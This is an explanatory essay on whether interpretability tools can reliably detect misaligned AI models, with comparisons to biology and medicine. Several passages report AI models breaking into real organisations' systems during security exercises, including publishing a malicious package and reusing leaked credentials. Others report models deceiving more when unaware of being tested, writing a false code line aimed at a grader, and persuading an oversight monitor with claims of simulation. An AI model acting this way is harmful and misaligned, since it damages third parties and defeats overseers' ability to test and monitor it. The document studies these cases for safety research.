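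Altering a model's activations can show whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the representation of being in a test in Claude Opus 4.7, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier generation. The company considered this moderately concerning and released the model. This is the strongest case of interpretability revealing something that behavioural tests missed, because ordinary test scores would have made the model look more honest than it was. However, suppressing one representation may also disturb others, so some of the increase could be a side effect.

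Measurements of evaluation awareness are hard to compare. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of audit transcripts. Astral Codex Ten gave a figure of 8 to 17 per cent, based on a probe of the same model. The two figures probably measure different things. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that a prompt's format can mislead probes. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests treating evaluation awareness as several loosely related phenomena, since a model's internal representations, statements and actions need not match.

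The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and testers can see this in its output. Mythos 5 also recognises tests at a significant rate, but does not always say so.

### Break-ins during security exercises

Anthropic's investigations of its models' break-ins show what interpretability can add after an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment gave them access.

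Mythos 5 did the most elaborate damage. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model generally described the internet as a simulation.

In July Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September it withdrew that view, writing that it should not have relied solely on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It instead attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

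Interpretability supported this change of view, but most of the evidence came from behavioural experiments:

- Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own. They judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so about 1 per cent of the time.
- The researchers replayed the transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from 11 to 88 per cent, but it went on to act outside the exercise about as often as before.
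- When researchers asked the model whether it might be causing real harm, it admitted the possibility 13 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 per cent when they described the answer as a private note.

The interpretability evidence was weaker. The model referred to its environment as simulated at 234 points, and at 44 of them the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, found signs of words such as "probably" at 11.6 per cent of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, though they are consistent with the experiments. It gives no comparison with similar text for the 44 points, and the autoencoder is known to invent details.

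The autoencoder also described 103 of the model's 2,430 answers to follow-up questions as rationalisation. Anthropic notes that the tool may simply have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. In another model, an internal research model, the signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on. Answers where it stopped served as a control, and the researchers found no reliable signal in them.

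Replays alone clearly explained Opus 4.7's behaviour. The model knew its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. When the researchers added a notice forbidding access, the share of replays in which it engaged with the target fell from about 69 to 23 per cent, and nearly all the remaining engagement was only reading pages or data. An explicit message from the operator reduced engagement to zero.

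### What interpretability missed

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 came to light without any look inside a model:

- Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later, as its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) recounts.
- OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own transcripts, which revealed the first three break-ins. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed.
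- Anthropic found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6, in August, while it was collecting transcripts for METR. Its first search had missed them.
- The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

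Interpretability tools had little chance of detecting the break-ins first, because they cost too much to run on so much text. After the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Even a single break-in run, which lasted 10 to 34 hours, was too long for a natural language autoencoder to describe token by token at a practical cost.

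Anthropic's audit before it released Mythos 5 did not suggest misalignment this severe, and cost does not explain why. The company had already examined the model's internals and found that they represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive. But it had never tested the model on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its rules. Tools that read activations show only what a model computes on the inputs it receives, so they miss problems that appear only on untested inputs.

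Reading the model's written reasoning could also make detection worse. An Anthropic monitor that reads reasoning and actions together flagged only about 1 per cent of what Mythos 5 did, because the model's claims about a simulation persuaded it. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. In the same review, the cyber classifiers that ship with Anthropic's public models, which use probes to read activations, flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each of the three main transcripts. But they detect hacking, which the exercises had asked for, so they would not have distinguished a break-in from a legitimate attempt at the task. Anthropic had switched them off for that reason.

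### How strong the record is

| Model and problem | Use of interpretability | What it added | Behavioural or other alternative | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, hidden motive (planted) | Discovery | Named the motive without training data in 12–15% of attempts | Searching the training documents | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 14 behaviours (planted) | Discovery | About 7 points over chat on the easiest models, a loss on the hardest | Tools using only outputs, up to 58% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
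| Claude Opus 4.6, replies in the wrong language | Explanation | Pointed to faulty training data | Outputs showed the fault but not the cause | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ignored tool results | Explanation | Traced the answer to an earlier calculation | A behavioural audit found the fault | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview, false line in its code | Discovery | Revealed unwritten reasoning about a grader | Checking the code would expose the lie but not the reason | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
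| Claude Opus 4.6, recognising tests | Confirmation | Signs on 10 of 16 tests | Follow-up questions, more realistic tests | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7, more deceptive than tests showed | Confirmation | Deception rose when researchers suppressed recognition of a test | More realistic tests might show some of it | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5, malicious package | Explanation | Weak signs of unstated doubt | Replays and follow-up questions gave stronger evidence | Anthropic |

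These cases support the lowest level of maturity, which is useful evidence. The tools have produced explanations that developers could act on, and in a few cases they revealed reasoning or behaviour that did not show in the outputs. None of the cases shows that the tools can reliably detect problems. Researchers have measured success rates only on planted problems, where the auditors missed the hidden behaviour in a large share of runs. Nobody knows how many natural faults the tools have missed in commercial models.

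Anthropic gives interpretability a minor role when it argues that a model is safe. Its February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6 described its interpretability work as "exploratory interpretability investigations". Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview argued that earlier models probably had no dangerous, coherent goals, mainly because they could not have hidden such goals for long in widespread use. Anthropic added that it was "further reassured" by its limited interpretability work.

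The record also relies heavily on Anthropic's own reports. The company trained most of these models, built many of the tools, and chose which cases to publish. Most of the researchers behind AuditBench are affiliated with Anthropic or its fellowship programme. Claude models graded many of the results, although people checked samples. In one check, two researchers read 186 of the autoencoder's descriptions and agreed with the grading model 97 per cent of the time on whether a description referred to a test.

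Anthropic has made some outside checks possible by publishing the Mythos 5 transcript and releasing autoencoders for open models. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four break-ins independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic did not mention activations in its description of the agreement. If METR cannot read them, it could check the replays and the questioning but would have to trust the interpretability results.

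## Why sceptics doubt that interpretability can be reliable in time

Interpretability has produced useful evidence about real models, but it is less clear that it can provide reliable detection or assurance. In May 2025, the month after Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in a personal capacity that it probably can't. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, writing with Laura Hiscott, argued the same in a separate critique that month.

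### Nanda's doubts about every method

Nanda expects that current research will not produce a highly reliable way to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. He does not define "highly reliable" precisely, but suggests it might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He also doubts that behavioural tests can be this reliable. He thinks people who argue for interpretability usually focus on the flaws of those tests and overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability, though he used to find their argument convincing.

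He originally wrote the post to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He then read Amodei's essay more closely and found that it does not explicitly make that claim, so he added a correction and an apology and changed the framing. Amodei describes a realistic path to reliable diagnosis without ruling out others. The two still disagree about how reliable that path could become.

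Nanda thinks interpretability is worth the investment as one layer of defence among several, because it may catch cases that the other layers miss. If a developer has five safeguards that each miss 20 per cent of dangerous acts, independently of one another, all five miss only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent, which would meet the 99.9 per cent standard. But if 1 per cent of dangerous acts come from a model that can get past every safeguard, the five together can never stop more than 99 per cent. Nanda is pessimistic about superintelligence for this second reason, since people cannot easily work out how a far smarter system would evade their plans.

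AI that can do most of the work of skilled researchers would probably arrive before superintelligence, and Nanda expects it to be far easier to check. He argues that a tool that helped only with these earlier systems would justify the investment, though he would probably try other methods first, such as reading a model's written reasoning. He is also unsure of his forecast, because he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover about interpretability.

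### Hendrycks and Hiscott on complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott object to one branch of interpretability, which tries to explain a model from its neurons and circuits upwards. They compare a model to the weather. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, because in a system with countless weak interactions the useful patterns appear at a higher level. Hendrycks and Hiscott would instead study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, and use these to detect or change properties such as honesty. They point out that Amodei's analogy to a medical MRI fits this approach, since an MRI shows blood flow in regions of the brain and cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

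Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the field's returns so far "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, barely changed in a 2020 test when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of texts. A DeepMind team spent months tracing how the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla performed one task, but their explanation held up less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that developers should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

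Part of this criticism still holds. The finding that partly random dictionaries score almost as well as trained ones repeats a problem seen earlier with saliency maps. But "roughly nonexistent" is no longer accurate, since interpretability has helped Anthropic trace a fault to training data and has been used to show that a model was less honest than its test scores suggested. Most of the findings about Claude in 2026 came from tools that read or alter whole patterns of activations, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to what they criticise.

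Their alternative also has weaknesses. Barez and colleagues report that steering directions extracted from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, and steering models to be more honest performed worst of the tools in AuditBench.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts disputes the claim about returns but concedes a good deal on safety. He credits interpretability with improvements to AI itself. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for language models. But as of August 2025 he had no safety success to cite. Goodfire uses the over-flattering ChatGPT update to argue for interpretability, but Potts thinks it is evidence against interpretability, because OpenAI fixed the fault by changing the training and the instructions, without identifying a circuit as far as the public knows.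 If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests began to fail.

### A harmful plan in the unexplained part

Nanda asks how much of a model people would have to understand before they could rule out deception: 90 per cent, 99 or 99.99. A simple calculation shows what each step is worth. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model contains a harmful plan, that the plan is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and that researchers would always recognise it. If they have explained a share c of the model and found nothing, the remaining risk is

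0.01(1 − c) / (1 − 0.01c).

Explaining 30 per cent of the model lowers the risk that it hides a plan to 0.7 per cent. Explaining 90 per cent lowers it to 0.1 per cent, and 99 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Every gain in coverage reduces the risk, which supports Amodei's point that partial progress counts, but partial progress may not be enough. A developer that released 50 models, each with an independent 0.1 per cent risk, would have about a 5 per cent chance that at least one hid a plan.

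Both assumptions about the plan could be wrong. Nanda thinks that models have some clean structure and a long tail of odd rules, special cases and half-learned habits. He guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are in the clean part, in which case researchers could lower the risk faster than the calculation suggests. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the opposite, because dangerous behaviour often arises in unusual cases, which simplified explanations tend to leave out. Researchers can also fail to recognise the features that matter. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a safety team examines the 1,000 features most related to malicious behaviour and finds that none causes deception, but a feature with a harmless label contributes to it.

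However, a probe with a known miss rate can flag a problem even if nobody understands the rest of the model, just as a medical test can detect a disease whose cause is unknown. Near-complete understanding is necessary for assurance, but not for reliably detecting problems that auditors can already describe and test for. Later evidence supports the premise where assurance is concerned, since Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 found no sign of misalignment as severe as the model's break-ins later showed.

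### How much the explanation leaves out

An explanation that covers 90 per cent of a model would be more useful if researchers could show that the other 10 per cent does little harm. But Barez and colleagues argue that researchers can't measure how much an explanation leaves out without already understanding the original model, which is what they need the explanation for.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, has done this for very small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. One has 10 weights, receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and must pick the smaller. ARC showed that its choice depends on the sign of

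a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that vary between six regions of possible inputs. In four regions the network always chooses correctly. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when the inputs are almost equal. From this ARC calculated an error rate of roughly 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate it measured by running the network. The explanation accounts for the network's failures as well as its successes, so there is little room for a surprise.

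ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights. The next network it studied in depth has 432 weights and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to explain in this way, and ARC's approximations become less accurate as the neurons become more complex.

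ARC could build a better network by hand using the same ideas, but it could not predict the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by running it on random inputs. ARC would consider a method that could do this a major breakthrough. GPT-2 XL has about 3.5 million times as many weights as the trained network.

Most auditors don't need a standard this strict, since they could accept a rough upper limit on the harm. But no such limit exists for a commercial model either. Barez and colleagues list as future work a theory that would limit how far a model's computations can differ from those of its readable copy. This premise is at least as strong as it was in 2025, though ARC's small successes show that the task is possible in principle.

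### New models and old tools

If an interpretability tool takes longer to rebuild than the time between model releases, it will always be at least one model behind. Researchers developed most current methods for ordinary transformers, and new designs can break them. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, can have more than 256 groups of neurons in a layer. Barez and colleagues explain that when a researcher alters the activations at one layer to test a circuit, later layers may send the token to different groups, which makes it hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the alteration and how much from the different routing. Diffusion language models fill in many tokens at once, so methods that explain a single next word do not carry over directly.

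The delay in adapting interpretability tools to new models is now a weaker reason for doubt when the tools read activations. Activation oracles take only hours to train and also work on altered versions of a model. Researchers have adapted steering directions and other methods, with mixed success, to models that replace attention with a running memory. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues described individual neurons in a mixture-of-experts model. The delay is still serious for circuits because transcoders take so much computing to train.

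AI labour could shorten the delay. Nanda mentions that AI systems doing research might inspect every feature in a dictionary in detail. At one minute each, checking the roughly 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take 200,000 hours, which 1,000 copies of an AI model working in parallel could finish in a little over eight days. Nanda notes that people would then have to trust the AI's readings, which would add a source of error.

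Speed also matters less if what researchers learn about one model applies to the next. This is one of the main arguments in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) by Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models. Gao expects human-level AI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. He compares fixing a model without understanding it to changing software settings at random until a program works again. The fix may last, but nobody can predict when it will fail.

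### Behaviour without a short description

Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation of the whole model that a person could keep in mind would have to compress it about a billion times. If that were possible, they argue, developers could have built a much smaller model. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

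Potts replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without being discouraged. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Neither argument shows that the explanations would be short, but an auditor doesn't need to keep a whole explanation in mind at once. Engineers can answer questions about a modern operating system by reading the relevant part, even though nobody remembers every line.

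A commenter on Gao's post argues that anyone who answers a question about a model by studying one part of it would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere makes the answer wrong, which would require understanding the whole model. The commenter adds that showing this is also hard in practice, because some parts of a network compensate when researchers disable others.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* largely accepts the sceptics' premise but disputes its importance. It argues that understanding AI completely, down to the neuron, is neither likely nor desirable, and that the practical questions are what happens first and whether screening for deception will take few enough resources to be feasible. A person could screen a model for deception without having to describe everything else in it.

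The evidence on this premise is mixed. Goodfire's work suggests that individual neurons have shorter descriptions than researchers assumed, but that the number of neurons that matter for each token seems to rise as models grow. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains the small circuit for quotation marks but only partly explains how a model works out the type of a variable in a program. The partial explanation did predict what the model would do.

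Sceptics also warn that a sufficiently capable model, or training against the readings themselves, could make a model's internal signals misleading.

### The defence of full reverse-engineering

Gao defends the most demanding goal, a complete understanding of how networks compute, though he says this is his own opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team. His main argument is that a detailed view can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is secretly working against its developers. A programmer who has a program print a few values learns a little from each run. With a debugger, which shows the program's state directly, the programmer may discover all at once that several assumptions were wrong.

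Nanda lists the lack of ground truth as a reason to doubt that researchers can measure progress. Gao thinks they can, by checking whether a model performs as well as before when its activations are replaced with ones predicted from written explanations, or when everything outside a circuit is disabled. By his account, the strongest versions of these tests give every existing method "a score of precisely zero", so researchers have to use weaker ones. He takes this as a sign that the field has room to improve. Tigges and colleagues have since reported a partial success with predicted activations.

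As evidence of progress, Gao compares the 2022 study of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 with OpenAI's sparse models. The GPT-2 circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a researcher can often fully understand the circuit in a day. Gao concedes that OpenAI trained the sparse models to be readable, whereas GPT-2 was an ordinary model, and that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are much harder to read than those in the published circuits. OpenAI calls the work "a very ambitious bet".

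Gao thinks researchers could produce a readable version of GPT-1 and use what they learn to build a readable GPT-2. He gives no dates, and he admits that full understanding "might not even be possible". His case depends on how valuable success would be. One supporter in the comments would call a line of research promising if it could produce useful results in ten years, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. Ten years from Gao's post is the end of 2035, which would be too late if the short forecasts for transformative AI are right, but early if the survey forecasts are.

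### Never reliable, or reliable too late

The sceptics' premises call for different responses. If the problem is that tools fall behind new models, more researchers, more computing, AI labour and slower AI development would all help. The same measures would probably also help with the lack of a limit on how much explanations leave out, because ARC has found such limits for tiny networks and may need time to extend them to larger ones, though its method may never scale.

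More time would not help if some behaviour has no description that a person could use, if a capable model can always make its internal signals misleading, or if the nearly complete understanding needed is out of reach. Developers who believe this should make narrower safety claims and avoid relying on a scan that finds no problems. They could still use interpretability as one safeguard among several, as Nanda suggests, or move resources to other methods, as Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

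Someone can hold both kinds of doubt at once. In the earlier calculation with short forecasts, a two-year delay in AI development raised the chance that interpretability matures first from 17 to 33 per cent. If there is also an even chance that interpretability never becomes reliable, those figures fall to 8 and 17 per cent, so the delay raises the chance by half as much.

The permanent objections are weaker against Anthropic's 2027 goal than against Amodei's longer-term vision, because the 2027 goal does not require a complete explanation or proof that a problem is absent. The greater threats to that goal are misleading signals and interpretability tools that fall behind the models.

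## How long reverse-engineering took in biology

Much of the debate about how fast interpretability can mature draws on comparisons with biology. Jeffrey's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* describes how some researchers approach language models as they would an unfamiliar organism. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interviewer compares the work to the Human Genome Project, and Eric Ho, chief executive of Goodfire, says his company thinks about that analogy a lot. The programme's host says Ho has predicted that people will fully decode neural networks by 2028. But after fully mapping a system's parts, biologists have usually needed decades more to work out how the system functions.

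### The worm and the fly

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, compared with about 100 billion in a human, according to MIT Biology's *Celebrating worm science*. In 1986 researchers published the worm's wiring diagram, pieced together from electron microscope images. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), the original reconstruction left a major gap, and wiring diagrams alone may not be enough to understand what a nervous system does.

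Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested that warning 37 years after the diagram appeared. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in the heads of 113 worms and recorded how the other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, or two-thirds of all pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram. Pairs that responded strongly in the simulation tended to respond more strongly in the worms, but the simulation predicted the size of the responses less accurately than assuming the average response for every pair. Agreement was still poor after the researchers adjusted the strength of every connection to fit their measurements.

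Part of the reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no connection with, which a wiring diagram does not show. In mutant worms with less of this signalling, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. Responses also varied between worms and between trials on the same pair of neurons. It took until December 2025 for *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* to describe a model that reproduces the activity of a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards.

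Research on fruit flies is more encouraging. In October 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fly's whole brain, about 139,000 neurons. One model built on it treats each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires past a threshold, and it correctly identified neurons that respond to sugar and start the fly feeding. Another group took the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting system and filled in the unknown connection strengths by training the model to detect motion. Many of the model's neurons behaved like those biologists had recorded in real flies. This training depended on knowing what the circuit was for, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective in an AI model does not know.

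### Genomes and the simplest cell

Biologists have sometimes worked out a system quickly. James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, and by 1966 researchers had worked out the genetic code, which translates triplets of DNA letters into the building blocks of proteins. The code has only 64 triplets, though, and is almost the same in all living things. The Human Genome Project finished its sequence in 2003, but biologists still disagree about how much of the DNA that does not code for proteins has a function. Clinical laboratories routinely report "variants of uncertain significance", changes in a patient's DNA that nobody can yet classify as harmful or harmless.

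Reverse-engineering has been hard even for bacteria, which should be much easier to understand than more complex organisms. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with a synthetic genome of 901 genes, and then tried to strip it down to the genes it needs to live. According to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* (2023), their first design, based on existing knowledge of what genes do, did not produce a living cell. They succeeded only after disrupting genes at random to see which ones the cell could do without.

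The minimal cell published in 2016 had 473 genes. Researchers could not assign a specific function to 149 of them, about 31 per cent, and could not place 79 of those in even a broad category, according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (2019). The cell needs nearly all its genes to live or to grow at a normal rate, so researchers could not dismiss the unexplained ones as unnecessary. In *Unknown unknowns*, Danchin and Fang (2016) proposed functions for a number of them by asking what jobs a cell needs done, as an engineer would.

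Ten years after researchers built the minimal cell, about 15 per cent of its protein-coding genes still have no known function, according to Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*. They predicted functions for about a quarter of these genes, partly with protein structures from AlphaFold, an AI system that did not exist when the cell was built. Laboratory experiments still have to confirm the predictions.

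Partial knowledge was nonetheless enough to simulate a whole cell. *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with one of the smallest known genomes, was sequenced in 1995, and in 2012 researchers published a model of its life cycle. According to *Multi-scale models of whole cells* (2023), this took 1,900 parameters from over 900 publications, 28 separate models of processes such as metabolism, and nearly 3,000 pages of code. *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* (2022) reports that the simulated cells matched real ones in growth rate, chemical composition and gene activity. Simulating one division took 10 hours, about as long as a real division (*Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, 2021). The model covers 401 of the bacterium's 525 genes, and *Designing minimal genomes using whole-cell models* (2020) used it to predict which genes the cell could lose.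 In interpretability terms, the model provides useful evidence about the cell without explaining all of it.

### A microchip and a radio

In all these cases biologists were short of data, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from poor measurements and how much from poor methods. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) separated the two by studying the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, as though it were a brain. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors, the switches that do its computing, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip, record everything in it and disable any part. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip as it started up three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

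The researchers knew what a good answer would look like, because engineering students learn it. The chip reads an instruction, decodes it, carries out an operation such as adding two stored numbers, saves the result and moves on to the next instruction. None of the methods produced this description.

| Method | What it returned | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,560 stopped every game from starting, 200 stopped two games, 186 stopped only one | No transistor is specialised for a game; each helps with simple operations such as addition |
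| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few tracked brightness closely | The five shown as examples had no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms similar to those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Infer which regions influence which | Some real influences | It missed others, including one between two of the chip's stores of numbers |
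| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns matching the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Correct, but little help in explaining how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording already had all the data, so more could not have helped. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking". They suggest making the chip repeat a single operation, using methods that look for hierarchy, and starting with better theories. For example, someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one.

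Interpretability researchers use similar methods, such as looking for the inputs that activate a feature and disabling parts of a circuit to see whether a behaviour stops. If disabling a transistor stopped only Donkey Kong, the transistor would pass a test of necessity for that game and a test of specificity against the other two games. An auditor who checked too few other behaviours could likewise wrongly conclude that a feature is specific to deception. Circuit researchers have avoided some of these problems by isolating one computation, as when they tested every sum of two numbers below 100.

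The chip may also be an unfairly hard case. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in their code, which the chip reads from memory, so the chip had no part dedicated to Donkey Kong. A neural network's skills are mostly in its own weights, so disabling its parts could reveal more. Jonas and Kording advise caution about generalising from processors to brains.

They took their idea from the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002) imagines biologists trying to repair a broken radio that has about a hundred components. They collect identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, remove them one at a time and argue over which part matters most. If one part has visibly burnt out, they will probably find it and replace it. If several parts are slightly out of tune, they will probably fail, because the fault does not show in the parts' appearance or connections.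 Lazebnik thinks an engineer would succeed because engineers share a precise, quantitative language for describing circuits. The complaint is still current in biology. Fine, Creeggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Philosophy of Biology* that theory can help with the problems created by large datasets.

Anthropic's discovery that faulty training examples were making Claude reply in the wrong language was like finding a burnt part in a radio. A harmful plan spread over several innocent-looking neurons, as in Neel Nanda's example, would be more like a radio that is out of tune. The weights already give interpretability researchers the exact, quantitative description that Lazebnik wanted for cells. But the researchers lack higher-level terms like the engineer's "amplifier", which let someone read an unfamiliar circuit without following every wire.

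### What is easier and harder about a neural network

David Bau of Northeastern University says in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals in a neural network within minutes. The challenge, he says, is to sift through them all. The usual way to study a white blood cell is to kill it and measure 20,000 variables once, according to Plesa's *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (2026). By contrast, researchers can run a model on the same input as often as they like, get the same activations each time, and change any weight. Randi and colleagues had to breed mutant worms to remove one kind of signalling, and even then could not get the same response twice from many neurons.

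The decades that biologists spent collecting data are a poor guide to how long interpretability will take, because researchers have a network's full wiring, the strength of every connection and a record of all its activity as soon as training ends. But the microchip experiment shows that researchers can have all this data and still lack the right methods.

Their size makes neural networks harder to reverse-engineer than the worm. Even GPT-2 XL has about a thousand times as many neurons. But artificial neurons are far simpler than living ones. The science historian Matthew Cobb also told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". If he is right, the worm's history is weaker evidence about neural networks, whether it seems encouraging or discouraging.

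Biologists also have the advantage of a subject that stays the same. A worm in 2026 has essentially the same nervous system as a worm in 1986, so forty years of findings accumulate. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so interpretability findings accumulate only if they carry over to the next model.

Making AI safe also requires a kind of answer that biologists rarely need. Randi and colleagues counted two neurons as connected only if one responded consistently and reliably to the other, and 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, met that standard. They left many other pairs unclassified, although some showed activity that would look like a response if seen in isolation. That standard is sensible for an atlas of how worms usually work, but an auditor worried about a model that deceives someone once in 100,000 conversations would need to know about the exceptions.

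AI could do much of the work, but so far it seems to help more with finding parts than with explaining them. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 AI agents had searched a huge DNA database and found a new enzyme system. The company's experts do not know what the system does, according to Bassi (2026), *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*.

### Treatment before mechanism

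Doctors have often used treatments that nobody could explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but researchers did not discover how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and factories were producing it in bulk by the 1940s. Biochemists worked out how it stops bacteria from building their cell walls about twenty years later. Doctors understood these drugs well enough to use them once they knew the dose, how often the drugs worked and what harm they did.

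Hyperdimensional and Ho, both writing about AI, point out that steam engines worked before anyone understood why. Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Ho adds that early steam engines sometimes exploded and became safer once engineers had the theory. In an interview published by the Poggio Lab at MIT, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas also uses the steam engine example, and his interviewer compares AI to electricity after Volta and before Maxwell. Alessandro Volta made his battery in 1800, and James Clerk Maxwell published his equations in the 1860s.

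A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957 and withdrew it in 1961, after doctors linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Researchers identified the protein through which the drug causes these defects in 2010. Doctors recognised the harm without knowing the mechanism, but only after the drug was in wide use, because nobody had properly tested it in pregnancy. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 similarly did not include the kind of security exercise in which the model broke into real systems.

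The medical comparison favours tools with measured error rates, such as probes, over a full explanation of a model. But unlike a drug, a model can recognise a test and act differently during it, so trials of a model may be less informative than trials of a drug. This gives developers more reason to look inside the model.

### The range of timescales

| Case | Starting point | State of understanding | Years between |
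|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic code | Structure of DNA, 1953 | Complete in 1966 | 13 |
| *Mycoplasma genitalium* | Genome sequence, 1995 | Whole-cell model covering 401 of 525 genes in 2012 | 17 |
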